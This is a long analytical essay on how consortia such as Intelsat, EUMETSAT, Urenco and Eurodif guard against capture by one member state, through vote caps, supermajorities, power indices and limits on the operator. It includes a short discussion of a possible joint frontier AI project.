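# Governance designs that keep one member from controlling a multinational infrastructure consortium

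## How one member can take control of a shared system

A multinational infrastructure consortium is a body through which several states, or firms they designate, jointly own and run a facility or system, such as a uranium enrichment plant or a fleet of satellites. States usually form one because the project costs too much for a single country or only works if many countries take part. Urenco, an enrichment company, was formed mostly because of cost. According to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an expert group that the International Atomic Energy Agency convened, Urenco's British, Dutch and German founders wanted secure fuel for their reactors in the early 1970s, and each country could have had that alone, but not at a competitive price. Politics also mattered, because an enrichment plant on German soil was a sensitive idea at the time. The first German-owned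 capacity was therefore built in the Netherlands, with an international team to run it.

The United States had the technology and money to build a global satellite system by itself, but it chose to build one jointly with other countries through Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes this choice largely to the Cold War. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled it. It also needed those countries to build ground stations, or at least to allow them.

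Six bodies supply most of the evidence on how such arrangements hold up:

- Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran a global network of communications satellites until its privatisation in 2001.
- EUMETSAT is the European intergovernmental organisation for weather satellites, with headquarters in Darmstadt, Germany.
- Airbus, the aircraft maker, began in 1970 as a French-German partnership, and the French, German and Spanish states own shares in it.
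- Urenco enriches uranium (raises the share of the isotope that reactors burn) at plants in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany.
- Eurodif was a French-led enrichment venture in which Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran helped to pay for a single plant in France.
- Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system.

Capture means that one member gains the power to direct the shared system, or to deny it to the others, against the agreed rules or the wishes of the rest. A member commands the system when it can make the system do something, such as move a satellite or sign a contract. A member denies the system when it keeps its partners from getting the service they helped to pay for. Denial is usually much easier, since a locked gate or a withheld export licence can be enough. For instance, France refused to deliver enriched uranium to Iran while Iran still held an indirect share in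 Eurodif, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. Such cases are typically hard to classify, because losing a vote or a contract is not capture, and one has to know what the rules were before calling a refusal capture.

### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, give the best-known account of how a state turns shared infrastructure against others. They argue that newcomers to a network tend to join where everybody else already is, so connections pile up on a few hubs. A state with physical or legal authority over a hub can then watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. It can also keep others from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint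 effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term more loosely, as a condition in which an actor exploits its place in a network for a bargaining advantage.

To control a shared system, a state with the hub on its soil also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. Farrell and Newman use this requirement to explain why the United States collected information from internet companies on its territory but mostly did not cut other countries off. In their account, it had committed itself at home to keeping online commerce free of government control.

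The main case is SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served some 11,000 financial institutions. Its founders had put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London, but SWIFT also kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas for the data, and the copy in Virginia made them especially hard to resist. SWIFT became a chokepoint in 2012, when the European Union, under American pressure and worried itself about Iran's nuclear programme, barred messaging services from dealing with listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them.

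Farrell and Newman think the United States might have struggled on its own to cut Iran off from SWIFT if a united Europe had opposed it, because SWIFT is based in Europe. Events in 2018 count somewhat against them, since SWIFT's European headquarters did little to protect it from US pressure. After Washington left the nuclear deal with Iran, the EU opposed a new cut-off, but SWIFT still delisted key Iranian institutions once the United States threatened it with sanctions. SWIFT said it did so for the stability of the financial system.

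Spreading a network's hubs among more powers does not necessarily reduce coercion. Farrell and Newman attribute to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye an older, more hopeful view that networks develop several hubs and lopsided dependence fades over time. Some of that may be happening. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell describes other powers using their own chokepoints against the United States.

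SWIFT belongs to banks rather than states, so it only partly fits the definition of a consortium. The same mechanism applies to consortia, probably more strongly, because their members deliberately build a single hub. They pool their money in one system to avoid wasteful duplication, which leaves them without a backup when one member closes it.

### Seven routes to capture

The most obvious route is votes. Under Intelsat's first agreements, for example, the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent, as Forethought notes.

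A member can also gain control through the operator, the firm or staff that runs the system day to day. Owners who meet a few times a year get most of their information from the operator. Comsat, a private company that the US government set up by statute, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years. It had ordered the first satellite before the partners signed any agreement.

Because the plant is on its territory, the host state can also take it over outright. The IAEA experts warn of the risk of a "breakout", in which the host expels the foreign staff, leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty and runs the plant without international control.

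A member that holds the keys or other technical controls can control a shared system from a distance. A well-protected satellite accepts only commands that carry the right cryptographic code, and an encrypted signal is unreadable without the key. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the signal that its GPS navigation satellites sent to civilian users. GPS has a single owner, but in a joint system whichever member held the controls could do the same. Secret know-how can give a member similar power. Only France held the sensitive technology inside the Eurodif plant, so when the plant needed replacing, its co-owners had to rely on a confidential French assessment of the technical risks.

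A member can also take control less visibly through its domestic law and courts, and the state does not have to start the case itself. *Société Eurodif and Others*, a law report published online by Cambridge University Press in 2021, concerns companies that tried to seize loan repayments due to Iran, although the agreement provided for arbitration.

Some systems depend on outside supplies that one member controls. Among Intelsat's founders, only the United States had rockets that could launch its satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes.

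Finally, a member can threaten to leave or to stop paying. After its first ten years, the treaty behind Urenco lets any of the three states withdraw on a year's notice. Such a threat gives a member power if it pays a large share or hosts something the others cannot replace. The strongest member can also gain control without doing anything, if its partners want to get out. In Eurodif, Italy and Iran had signed up for more fuel than they could use. Italy tried to change its terms, Iran got most of its initial investment back, and the French share grew as a result.

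| Route | Protection meant to close it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Vote caps, supermajorities, double majorities | A ceiling on one member's votes; a required share above one half; a count of members as well as of weighted votes |
| The operator | Limits on ownership, independent management | No member can buy control or give the managers orders |
| Territory | Facilities in several countries | No single host can seize or stop everything |
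| Keys and technical controls | Split custody | Any *k* of *n* key holders can act together, and fewer cannot |
| Domestic law and courts | Immunity, headquarters agreements, arbitration | A treaty keeps the host's courts and officials out, and an outside tribunal settles disputes |
| Outside supplies | Second suppliers, stocks of spares | The system can run for a time without the member that sells the part |
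| Threats to leave or stop paying | Notice periods, division of work | Leaving takes time and costs the leaver something |

The protections in the last two rows are the weakest. A founding treaty can promise supplies, but it cannot create a second rocket industry. Division of work does a bit better, mainly by limiting a departing member's ability to expand. After Urenco reorganised in 1993, it concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. The IAEA experts judged that a country which left could keep its existing plant running but would have great trouble making centrifuges for new capacity.

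Members can also change routes. SWIFT's banks governed it as a cooperative, and that did nothing to stop a subpoena.

### The power to block

Every rule that stops one member from commanding gives somebody a power to block. With votes one can see this in a line of arithmetic. Suppose the largest member holds a share *w* of the votes and a decision needs a share *q*. The member can pass decisions alone if *w* ≥ *q*. The others can pass them without it only if 1 − *w* ≥ *q*. To take away both its command and its veto, the drafters need

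*w* < *q* ≤ 1 − *w*,

which is possible only if *w* is below one half. A member with 40 percent of the votes cannot command under a two-thirds rule, but it can block everything, because the others have only 60 percent. A threshold of 55 percent would remove both powers. For a member with 60 percent no threshold does the job, and the drafters have to cap its votes or live with its veto.

Split custody has the same structure. If any *k* of *n* holders can together use a key, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can freeze it by refusing. Three holders can therefore freeze a three-of-five key, and any single holder can freeze a five-of-five key.

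The best way to site facilities depends on whether they can replace one another. Farrell and Newman point out that states must cooperate to exploit hubs that lie in several jurisdictions, so spreading sites across countries can help keep one member from taking control. But if the system cannot work without all of its sites, each host can stop the whole system.

The power to block decisions can also give one member control. Satellites wear out and budgets run for a year or so, so a member that can veto new satellites or new budgets can eventually deny the others use of the system. Vetoes also slow decisions. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), who want mid-sized powers to build AI together, argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that lengthy consensus procedures hampered some earlier joint ventures. They propose giving appointed managers operational autonomy under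 the member states' oversight. That may well be right, but it moves power to the operator, and the members then have to make sure that nobody takes control of the operator.

### When a protection counts as proven

A protection counts as proven only if a member had the motive and the means to take control, tried, and was stopped by that protection. Most of these bodies ran for decades without an open seizure, but this doesn't show that their rules prevented one, because the members may not have wanted control. A protection that no member has tried to overcome is untested, however well drafted.

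SWIFT's history shows why the test should include motive. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying that it was a carrier, like a telephone company, and that the authorities should ask the banks. This position held for most of the decade, mostly because the demands were mild, and an observer in 1999 could reasonably have called it a working protection. SWIFT gave way after the American motive became far stronger.

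Intelsat's early record is also ambiguous. Its governing committee took most decisions unanimously, which could equally mean that the voting rules restrained the United States or that the United States was getting what it wanted. The IAEA experts made an informed judgement that Urenco's model could make a breakout "extremely difficult", but only an attempted breakout could prove them right.

This test is unfair to good protections, because a rule that deters takeover attempts never gets tested by one. Records showing that a government considered a takeover and dropped the idea because of a particular rule would be good evidence that the rule works, though not proof. Without such records, it seems most accurate to call the rule untested rather than failed.

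### Frontier AI, weights and compute

Frontier AI is the most capable general AI at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines it as the general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability but includes specialised domains. It sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power because the boundary keeps moving. A charter with a fixed threshold would probably become outdated quickly.

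Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, and training adjusts them repeatedly (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, glossary). Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of a leading training run at about $0.5 billion in 2025 and projected $6.6 billion for 2028. They also put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent in late 2025, and they concede that sufficient computing power means, in practice, American-made chips. A joint project would therefore be open to control through outside supplies from the start.

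An AI model's weights are a file, so a member that copies them has the entire model and can run it on its own chips, regardless of how the consortium votes. By contrast, a state that left Intelsat could not take the satellites with it. The original weights also stay in place, so the other members may not notice the copying.

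## Weighted votes, vote caps and supermajorities

Most consortia use weighted votes, allotted in proportion to what each member pays or uses, because the members who pay most will rarely join on equal terms with those who pay least. Under weighted voting alone, a member with more than half the votes controls the system, so drafters usually add a vote cap, a supermajority or a double majority, which counts members as well as weighted votes. All of these rules change the size of the blocking minority, the smallest set of votes that can stop a decision.

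### A share of votes is not a share of power

*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) gives an example in which three members hold 4, 2 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 4 of the 7. The largest member decides everything, so the other two have no power even though they hold three sevenths of the votes.

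The Banzhaf index is a standard way to measure this. Take every possible coalition, meaning every set of members who might vote yes together. A member has a swing whenever its vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If member *i* has *s*ᵢ swings, its index is

*β*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ),

which is its share of all the swings. Here is what happens to the three members as the threshold rises:

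| Votes needed, out of 7 | Member with 4 votes | Member with 2 votes | Member with 1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each member has the same number of votes in every row. At a threshold of 5, the member with one vote is as powerful as the member with two, because the largest member needs the support of only one of them. At 6, the member with one vote again has no power. At 7, decisions must be unanimous, so every member has a veto and the weights don't matter.

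The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is a strong assumption about governments that have known each other for decades. Felsenthal's index, which Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues build on, counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, because each partner then gets a larger share of the gains. Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977 to treat members who regularly act together as a group that first bargains as one and then divides its power. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues accept that no single index suits every purpose, and the history of Intelsat supports this.

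### Intelsat's rules of 1964

Intelsat's interim agreements gave each member a quota, which set its share of the costs and its votes on the governing committee. The negotiators estimated the quotas from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, and calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American figure further, according to Forethought.

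The treaty's annex, as printed by the British government in *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (HMSO, 1966), gives the American share as 61.0 percent. Forethought's figure of 60.1 must be wrong, because the quotas add up to 100 only with the annex's figure. Fifteen Western European signatories together held 30.5 percent, including 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.

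Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast in the committee, so the United States could make them alone as long as there was a quorum. For a quorum, the members present had to hold at least 8.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 69.5 in all. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 69.5, so the committee could have met even if all of Western Europe had walked out.

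Fourteen kinds of decision needed more. They included the type of satellite system, the main budget categories, contracts above $500,000, launches, the charges to users and the manager's pay. On these the members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, which made 73.5. If Western Europe voted as one bloc, the sums were short:

- The United States with Canada, Australia and Japan had 69.5, which was not enough.
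- The United States with Europe had 91.5.
- Everybody except the United States had 39.

A decision therefore passed if the United States and Europe both wanted it and failed otherwise. The United States had 61 percent of the votes and Europe had 30.5 percent, but each had half the power. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent of the votes and no power, like the smallest member in the third row of the table above.

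The treaty relaxed this rule for the first global system, which the members hoped to have in service by late 1967. If the committee had not settled on a type of satellite within 60 days, the extra requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5. The same applied to budgets, contracts and launches for that system and for the experimental satellite before it. The United States could now reach the threshold if Canada, Australia and Japan all voted with it. Nine coalitions win under this rule. The United States has a swing in all nine, Europe in seven, and Canada, Australia and Japan in one each. Of these 19 swings, the United States has about 47 percent, Europe 37 percent and each of the others 5 percent.

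The margin equals the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, which can hardly be a coincidence. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on bringing them into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans. The clause let Europe delay the first system but not block it permanently. It also gave each of the three countries a veto whenever Europe was opposed, which might have been quite valuable to them. Felsenthal's index would not capture this veto power. The smallest winning coalition is still the United States with Europe, so the index gives the other three a score of zero under either rule.

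### What happened if Europe split

The Europeans negotiated the treaty as a bloc, but it didn't require them to vote as one. Every signatory with a quota of at least 1.5 had its own seat on the committee, and signatories with smaller quotas could share a seat if their combined quotas reached 1.5.

With members voting separately, the United States could get the 12.5 votes it needed from any combination of them. Britain and France together had 14.5, and Britain, Canada and Japan had 14.15. France and West Germany had 12.2, so one more partner would have been needed. To block a decision, opponents had to hold more than 26.5 of the 39 non-American votes. Britain, France and West Germany, Europe's three largest members, together had only 20.6 and could not block one on their own.

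Europe's veto therefore depended on almost complete unity. If Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States, four European votes were enough to defeat the veto. Any one of the three large European members had that many, and so did Italy and Switzerland together.

The ten smallest European signatories were too small for seats of their own, so any calculation has to assume how they shared seats. Suppose that Denmark, Norway and Sweden share one, Spain and Portugal share another, and the remaining five share a third. The United States then faces eleven other representatives, who can divide between yes and no in 2,048 ways. The table shows the Banzhaf index and the share of these divisions in which an American proposal passes.

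| Extra votes needed | How Europe votes | United States | Europe | Canada, Australia and Japan together | American proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | As a bloc | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 12.5 | Separately | 54% | 36% | 10% | 83% |
| 8.5 | As a bloc | 47% | 37% | 16% | 56% |
| 8.5 | Separately | 73% | 20% | 6% | 94% |

The last column seems more informative than the index. Under the 12.5 rule, splitting Europe changes the American index by only four points but raises the chance of passing a proposal from a half to more than four fifths. The index doesn't show this because it divides a fixed total among the members, and a divided Europe has many more small swings to count. Governments don't vote by coin toss, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they do indicate that the supermajority seriously restrained the United States only while Europe voted as a bloc.

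### The floor under the American share

The treaty made room for new members by shrinking every quota in proportion, but it limited the newcomers' original quotas to a combined 17 percent. New members could therefore reduce the American share to no less than 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent, which Forethought rounds to 50.5. (Its figure of 60.1 would have given a floor of 49.9, which is another reason to think that somebody swapped two digits.) The share could have fallen lower if the United States had declined to pay its part of spending beyond the planned $200 million, as members had a right to do.

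The floor was above one half, so it protected the United States' power to carry ordinary decisions alone, as well as the veto that Forethought describes. On the fourteen important questions, the United States would have kept its veto with any share above 43.75 percent, because only below that level could the others outvote it by the required 12.5 percentage points.

New members also weakened Europe, though less visibly, by diluting its votes and giving the United States other countries to turn to for support. Once newcomers held about 4.4 percent of the vote, the United States could in principle pass important decisions over the objections of a united Europe if the newcomers, Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with it. This may not have happened often, because the newcomers would have needed seats on the committee and a common view. But the European veto that looked secure in 1964 now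 depended on how countries outside Europe voted. By early 1969 Intelsat had 67 members.

### What the unanimous votes mean

Most interim decisions were unanimous, which is less surprising given that the treaty required the committee to seek agreement before voting. The unanimous votes do not show how members reached that agreement.

The United States may have held back from outvoting its allies because doing so in public would have spoiled the propaganda success it wanted. Such political restraint would have worked under any voting rule, or without one.

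Another possibility is that members bargained before the vote. A member that needed 12.5 more votes would settle with another member before the meeting, and the proposal would then pass without opposition. Members could bargain over contracts, which under the treaty were to go to their industries in rough proportion to their quotas when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. A European government could support a satellite in exchange for work on it, and the record would show only a unanimous vote.

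The remaining possibility is that the United States dominated the others, who voted yes because they expected to lose or had no alternative. Some evidence supports this. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that their technology was not good enough. Comsat, as manager, drew up the programmes and budgets on which the committee voted and recommended the type of satellite. The choice of satellite was probably the most important of the early years, and the United States got the geostationary satellites it wanted.

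The committee's last big task was to report on what should replace the interim arrangements. It unanimously recommended a permanent organisation with an assembly of all members, a governing body and a management body. The American representative thus agreed to a structure that would probably reduce American control, which is slight evidence that the United States did not simply dominate the committee. Statements in INTELSAT's *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) suggest that some members were dissatisfied despite years of agreement. Canada asked for an organisation "genuinely international in scope and character" whose policy-making took fair account of all its members. Switzerland complained that about half the countries in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications,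 had not found it possible to join on the existing terms.

Most plausibly, members bargained over contracts and budgets while the United States dominated the basic design. Committee minutes could settle this if they recorded an American proposal that failed, or changed, because it lacked the 12.5 votes it needed. Forethought gives no example. Without such a case, the 1964 supermajority rule counts as untested, even though members voted under it for more than eight years.

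### Why the United States accepted a smaller share

In 1964 the United States secured early control by agreeing to negotiate permanent arrangements later. The interim agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969, and the American government to call a conference within three months of the report. The permanent arrangements had to be open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, protect the members' investments, and give every party a chance to help set general policy.

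This was only a promise to negotiate. The agreement set a target date of January 1970 for the new arrangements, but it had no expiry date and stayed in force until replaced. The replacement needed ratification by two thirds of the interim members, holding at least two thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the replacement. The 1964 rules therefore did not force it to accept a smaller share, and something else must explain why it did.

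Forethought explains it mainly by timing. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race, and it wanted Intelsat in place before a large expansion of transatlantic cable capacity, planned for 1966, made satellites less attractive. American officials also thought that the decisions with the most lasting consequences, above all the choice of satellite, would come first, and that influence would matter less afterwards. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted a second negotiation and the Americans tried to delay it as long as they could. The American negotiators expected from the start to make promises about the permanent phase in exchange for control of the interim one.

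The system's purpose probably mattered too. The United States wanted a single global network with as many countries as possible, so it needed members to want to stay. Any state could leave the interim agreement on three months' notice. If dissatisfied Europeans had built regional satellites, they could have taken the most profitable traffic with them. Malaysia's delegate warned the 1969 conference that regional systems for rich countries would leave poor ones to pay for the global system. The threat was weak in 1964, when Europe could not have built a rival system, but it became more credible every year.

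The negotiation took much longer than planned. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* (1969) includes an American contribution on the permanent arrangements dated October 3, 1967, more than a year before the committee's report was due. The conference opened in February 1969 and met again in 1970 without producing a final text. Japan and Australia, two of the countries the United States had brought in as counterweights to Europe, then proposed a compromise, which a working group used to draft the agreement. The members settled the text in May 1971, and it took effect on February 12, 1973.

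A promise to renegotiate limits a dominant member only if that member expects to grow weaker or needs its partners' goodwill later. Forethought, which offers Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project, notes that a country expecting its lead to grow would have less reason to make such a promise.

### The rules of 1971

The permanent agreement, which the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) reproduces, tied each member's investment share to its actual use of the satellites, so members that used more paid more and owned more. Votes on the Board of Governors, which ran the system, were based only on international traffic and on domestic traffic that crossed the sea, foreign territory or severe natural barriers. Other domestic traffic increased what a member paid but not its voting share.

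No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. Any excess went to the other governors in equal parts, which favoured those with small shares. If a member's use entitled it to 60 percent of the votes on a board of twenty, the other nineteen governors would each gain a little over one percentage point, so a governor with one percent would end up with about two.

The cap alone would not have ended the American veto, since decisions on matters of substance needed two thirds of the weighted votes. The drafters dealt with this by adding a second way to decide. A proposal passed if it had either:

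- the support of at least four governors who together held two thirds of the weighted votes, or
- the support of all the governors but three, whatever their votes added up to.

On a board of twenty, any seventeen governors could therefore override a member with 40 percent. To block a proposal, the United States needed three other governors to vote with it or stay away. To pass one by voting weight, it needed at least three partners with another 26.7 percent between them, whereas it had previously been able to decide ordinary matters alone. All the governors but three could also hold a valid meeting, so a large member could not stop the Board from meeting by walking out.

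The override has almost no effect on the Banzhaf index. On a board of twenty where one governor has 40 percent of the votes and the other nineteen share the rest equally, the large member's index is about 30 percent. Removing the override changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because coalitions of seventeen or more without the large member are a tiny fraction of all possible coalitions. Power indices are useful for studying everyday bargaining, but they are rather misleading about emergencies such as an attempt at capture, when one member may face nearly all the others. The drafters had to plan for that coalition even though it makes up so little of the index.

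An Assembly sat above the Board. Each state had one vote there, and matters of substance needed two thirds of those present and voting. The telephone companies and agencies that held the shares had their own Meeting of Signatories. Forethought describes this body as voting by use, but the treaty clearly gave each participant one vote. Both bodies had limited powers. The Assembly could consider general policy and long-term aims, but mostly it could only make recommendations, while the Board decided on satellites, contracts and budgets.

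The Assembly did have power over the treaty itself. In INTELSAT (1971), another copy of the agreement, the article on amendments sets two alternative thresholds, as the Board's voting rule does. An amendment approved by the Assembly took effect once two thirds of the states had ratified it, if they also held two thirds of the investment shares, or once 85 percent of the states had, regardless of their shares. It then bound every member, including those that had voted no. A large owner could therefore be outvoted even on the rules that protected it, and would then have to accept the result or leave.

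The Board's rules left a gap for procedural questions, which needed only a simple majority of governors, with one vote each. The chairman decided which questions were procedural, and overruling that decision took two thirds of the governors present and voting. A friendly chairman could in theory have helped small members outvote a large one by classing a question as procedural. More importantly, the rules governed only Intelsat's own decisions and did not bind the US Congress, whose legislation later pushed Intelsat into privatisation.

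### EUMETSAT: different majorities for different decisions

EUMETSAT starts from the opposite end. Under EUMETSAT's *Convention for the establishment of a European Organisation* (2017), each state has one vote in the Council, and contributions come in only as a second condition for some decisions. The Convention sorts decisions into groups with different majorities:

| Majority required | Main decisions |
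|---|---|
| All member states | New mandatory programmes; admitting members; the five-year ceiling on the general budget; loans; cost overruns above 10%; dissolution |
| Two thirds of the states voting, with two thirds of contributions | Financial and staff rules; data policy for mandatory programmes; expelling a member; moving the headquarters |
| Half of the states voting, with two thirds of contributions | Annual budgets; overruns up to 10%; approval of the accounts |
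| Two thirds of the states voting | Appointing or dismissing the director-general; technical specifications; agreements with member states |
| More than half of the states voting | Senior staff appointments; anything the Convention does not mention |

The rules appear intended to let a state refuse a new commitment but not hold up the running of a programme it has already agreed to. Each state can veto the next generation of satellites, but only a state that pays more than a third of the contributions can veto next year's budget for the present generation. That limits the risk that a member deprives a shared system of money by blocking its budget year after year. The protection is incomplete because satellite programmes do run over budget, and a mandatory programme that exceeds its budget by more than 10 percent needs unanimity again.

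Two of the double-majority decisions matter particularly for capture. The other members can move the headquarters away from Germany without German agreement if they have two thirds of the votes and the contributions. They can also expel a member that does not meet its obligations. Members choose the director-general by a count of states alone, so a large contribution gives a member no extra say in the choice.

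The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has a similar double majority rule. Some decisions, including minor ones such as the choice of working languages, need the support of two thirds of its member states, and those states must provide two thirds of the contributions.

EUMETSAT caps votes in its optional programmes, which only interested states join. Measures to carry out such a programme need the support of one third of the participating states, representing two thirds of the contributions. No state's weight can exceed 30 percent, even if it pays more. When one state is at the cap, the others hold 70 percent, which is more than two thirds, so that state can't block a measure alone and no override is needed. Under a 40 percent cap like Intelsat's, the others would hold only 60 percent, and the largest state would keep its veto.

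This works only if the other members' votes add up to 70 percent of the total. Intelsat's agreement specified what happened to votes above the cap, but the voting article of EUMETSAT's Convention does not. Suppose a state pays 45 percent of a programme, and the Council counts its weight as 30 and the others' as 55. The others then have about 65 percent of the total, just short of two thirds, so the large contributor keeps its veto. A drafter who copies the 30 percent cap should also copy Intelsat's sentence about the excess.

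Even with that fix, the cap applies only to decisions about running optional programmes. Every participant must agree to change a programme's founding declaration or admit another state.

### The IMF and the 85 percent threshold

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial difficulty, does not cap members' votes, and its highest threshold protects its largest member. Its 191 member states hold votes based mainly on their financial contributions. According to Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues, a decision needs 50, 70 or 85 percent of the votes, depending on its importance. The same thresholds apply on the Executive Board, where 25 directors handle daily business and most vote for a group of countries.

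When a decision needs 85 percent of the votes, any member with more than 15 percent can block it. The United States is the only country with a share that large. It has far too few votes to control the Fund, but it can block the most important decisions. The threshold also protects smaller members, because enough of them together can block a decision, but unlike the United States they have to organise to do so. Changes to members' quotas also need 85 percent, so the United States can block a redistribution that would take away its veto.

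Approval by 85 percent of member states was enough to pass an Intelsat amendment, regardless of how much those states owned, so the largest member could not block one alone. The IMF also uses an 85 percent threshold, but applies it to weighted votes, which lets its largest member block changes to the balance of power.

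## Limits on ownership and an independent management

Voting rules do little to restrain a member whose own firm is the operator, because the operator usually writes the proposals the others vote on.

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out in 1978 how much power this gives. Suppose a board spends *s* at present and would like to spend a larger sum *m*, but can only accept or reject what the manager proposes. If it minds overspending as much as underspending, it will accept anything up to

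2*m* − *s*.

A board that spends 60 and would like to spend 100 will accept 140 rather than stay at 60. The worse the board's present situation, the more spending the manager can get it to approve, which gives the manager a strong advantage in a satellite consortium with nothing in orbit yet.

The members could avoid this by amending the proposal down to 100. But to amend a satellite programme, they need engineers who understand it and cost estimates they trust, and most members depend on the operator for both. The operator also writes the specifications and judges the bids, so it can decide who wins a contract before the board sees it.

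Intelsat and Airbus used different methods to limit any one member's control. Intelsat's members took the management away from the company that owned the largest share. Airbus's partners merged their firms into one company and later limited how much of it each government could own and whom each could appoint.

### Comsat as owner and manager

Forethought reports that telecommunications carriers held half the shares in Comsat, Intelsat's first manager, and the general public held the other half. Six of Comsat's fifteen directors represented the carriers, six represented the public, and the US President appointed the other three. Comsat held the American share in Intelsat, cast the American votes and managed the system, so the largest owner was also the contractor the owners were supposed to supervise. An American negotiator, interviewed for COMSAT History's *Abbott Washburn*, recalled that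 Intelsat had for six years been "very much a creature of the United States".

The best description of the manager's job comes from a British paper in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). About 400 people seemed to be doing it, most of them highly qualified. The British went through their tasks and estimated how soon an international staff could take over each one:

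| Task | What it covered | When a new staff could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, legal services, information | Accounts, legal work, publicity | Early |
| Secretariat | Support for the governing committee | Early |
| Operations | Planning and maintenance, coordination with ground stations, monitoring | Fairly early |
| Technical work and procurement | Research, specifications, judging bids, placing contracts, arranging launches, controlling satellites in orbit | Probably after several years |

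The role in the last row carried most of the power, and the other members were least able to take it over. The secretariat also mattered, because Comsat supported the meetings at which the other members supervised it.

The American government understood the value of this position. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (Doyle and Miller, 1968), a set of internal papers written to prepare the American side for the 1969 conference, lists two aims for the talks on management. One was efficiency, and the other was "the maximum degree of U.S. control of and through the Manager" that the partners would tolerate and that Intelsat's reputation as an international body could withstand.

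The same papers discuss what the United States should ask for if it had to give up its veto on the governing body. Their example of a fair exchange is a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for a set number of years. The government thus valued the operator's job roughly as highly as a veto, a judgment that governments seldom put in writing.

The American draft included a procedure for replacing Comsat as manager, in which the governing body would propose a successor and an assembly of all members would approve the change. But both bodies needed the support of two thirds of the investment shares, and the United States expected to hold more than a third for at least three to five years, so the other members could not have dismissed Comsat without American consent. According to the internal papers, many partners would probably find the proposal unacceptable, and no version had much chance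 if the United States could decide the matter alone.

### What the other members objected to

Doyle and Miller report that virtually all members were satisfied with Comsat's work, and almost all accepted that only Comsat could provide the technical management. Objections to Comsat's role as manager came mostly from Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and concerned the conflict of interest that arises when one owner supplies the whole management. Developing countries showed little interest in the question.

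Switzerland and France had already complained that an American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, had interfered in the programme for the third generation of satellites, Intelsat III, after Intelsat had agreed it. The commission could do so because it regulated Comsat. The American government responded by exempting Comsat from the commission's rules on buying equipment when Comsat acted as Intelsat's manager. It also set up a channel for giving Comsat official guidance "on appropriate issues and in a timely fashion", which probably did little to reassure the other members.

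Doyle and Miller raise a harder version of the same problem, in which the United States has lost its veto and the governing body orders a satellite that the American regulator refuses to authorise. They could not say whether Comsat would be free to take part. If it were not, the United States would still have a veto through its regulator, although the voting rules gave it none.

Switzerland also objected to the legal arrangement. In its paper in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Committee II* (1969), it noted that Intelsat had no legal personality, so it could not own property or sign contracts in its own name. Comsat signed on its behalf. If a satellite builder failed to deliver, the other members could claim only through Comsat, and no document clearly stated what Comsat owed them. Sovereign states were thus "dependent on a private corporation controlled by local law".

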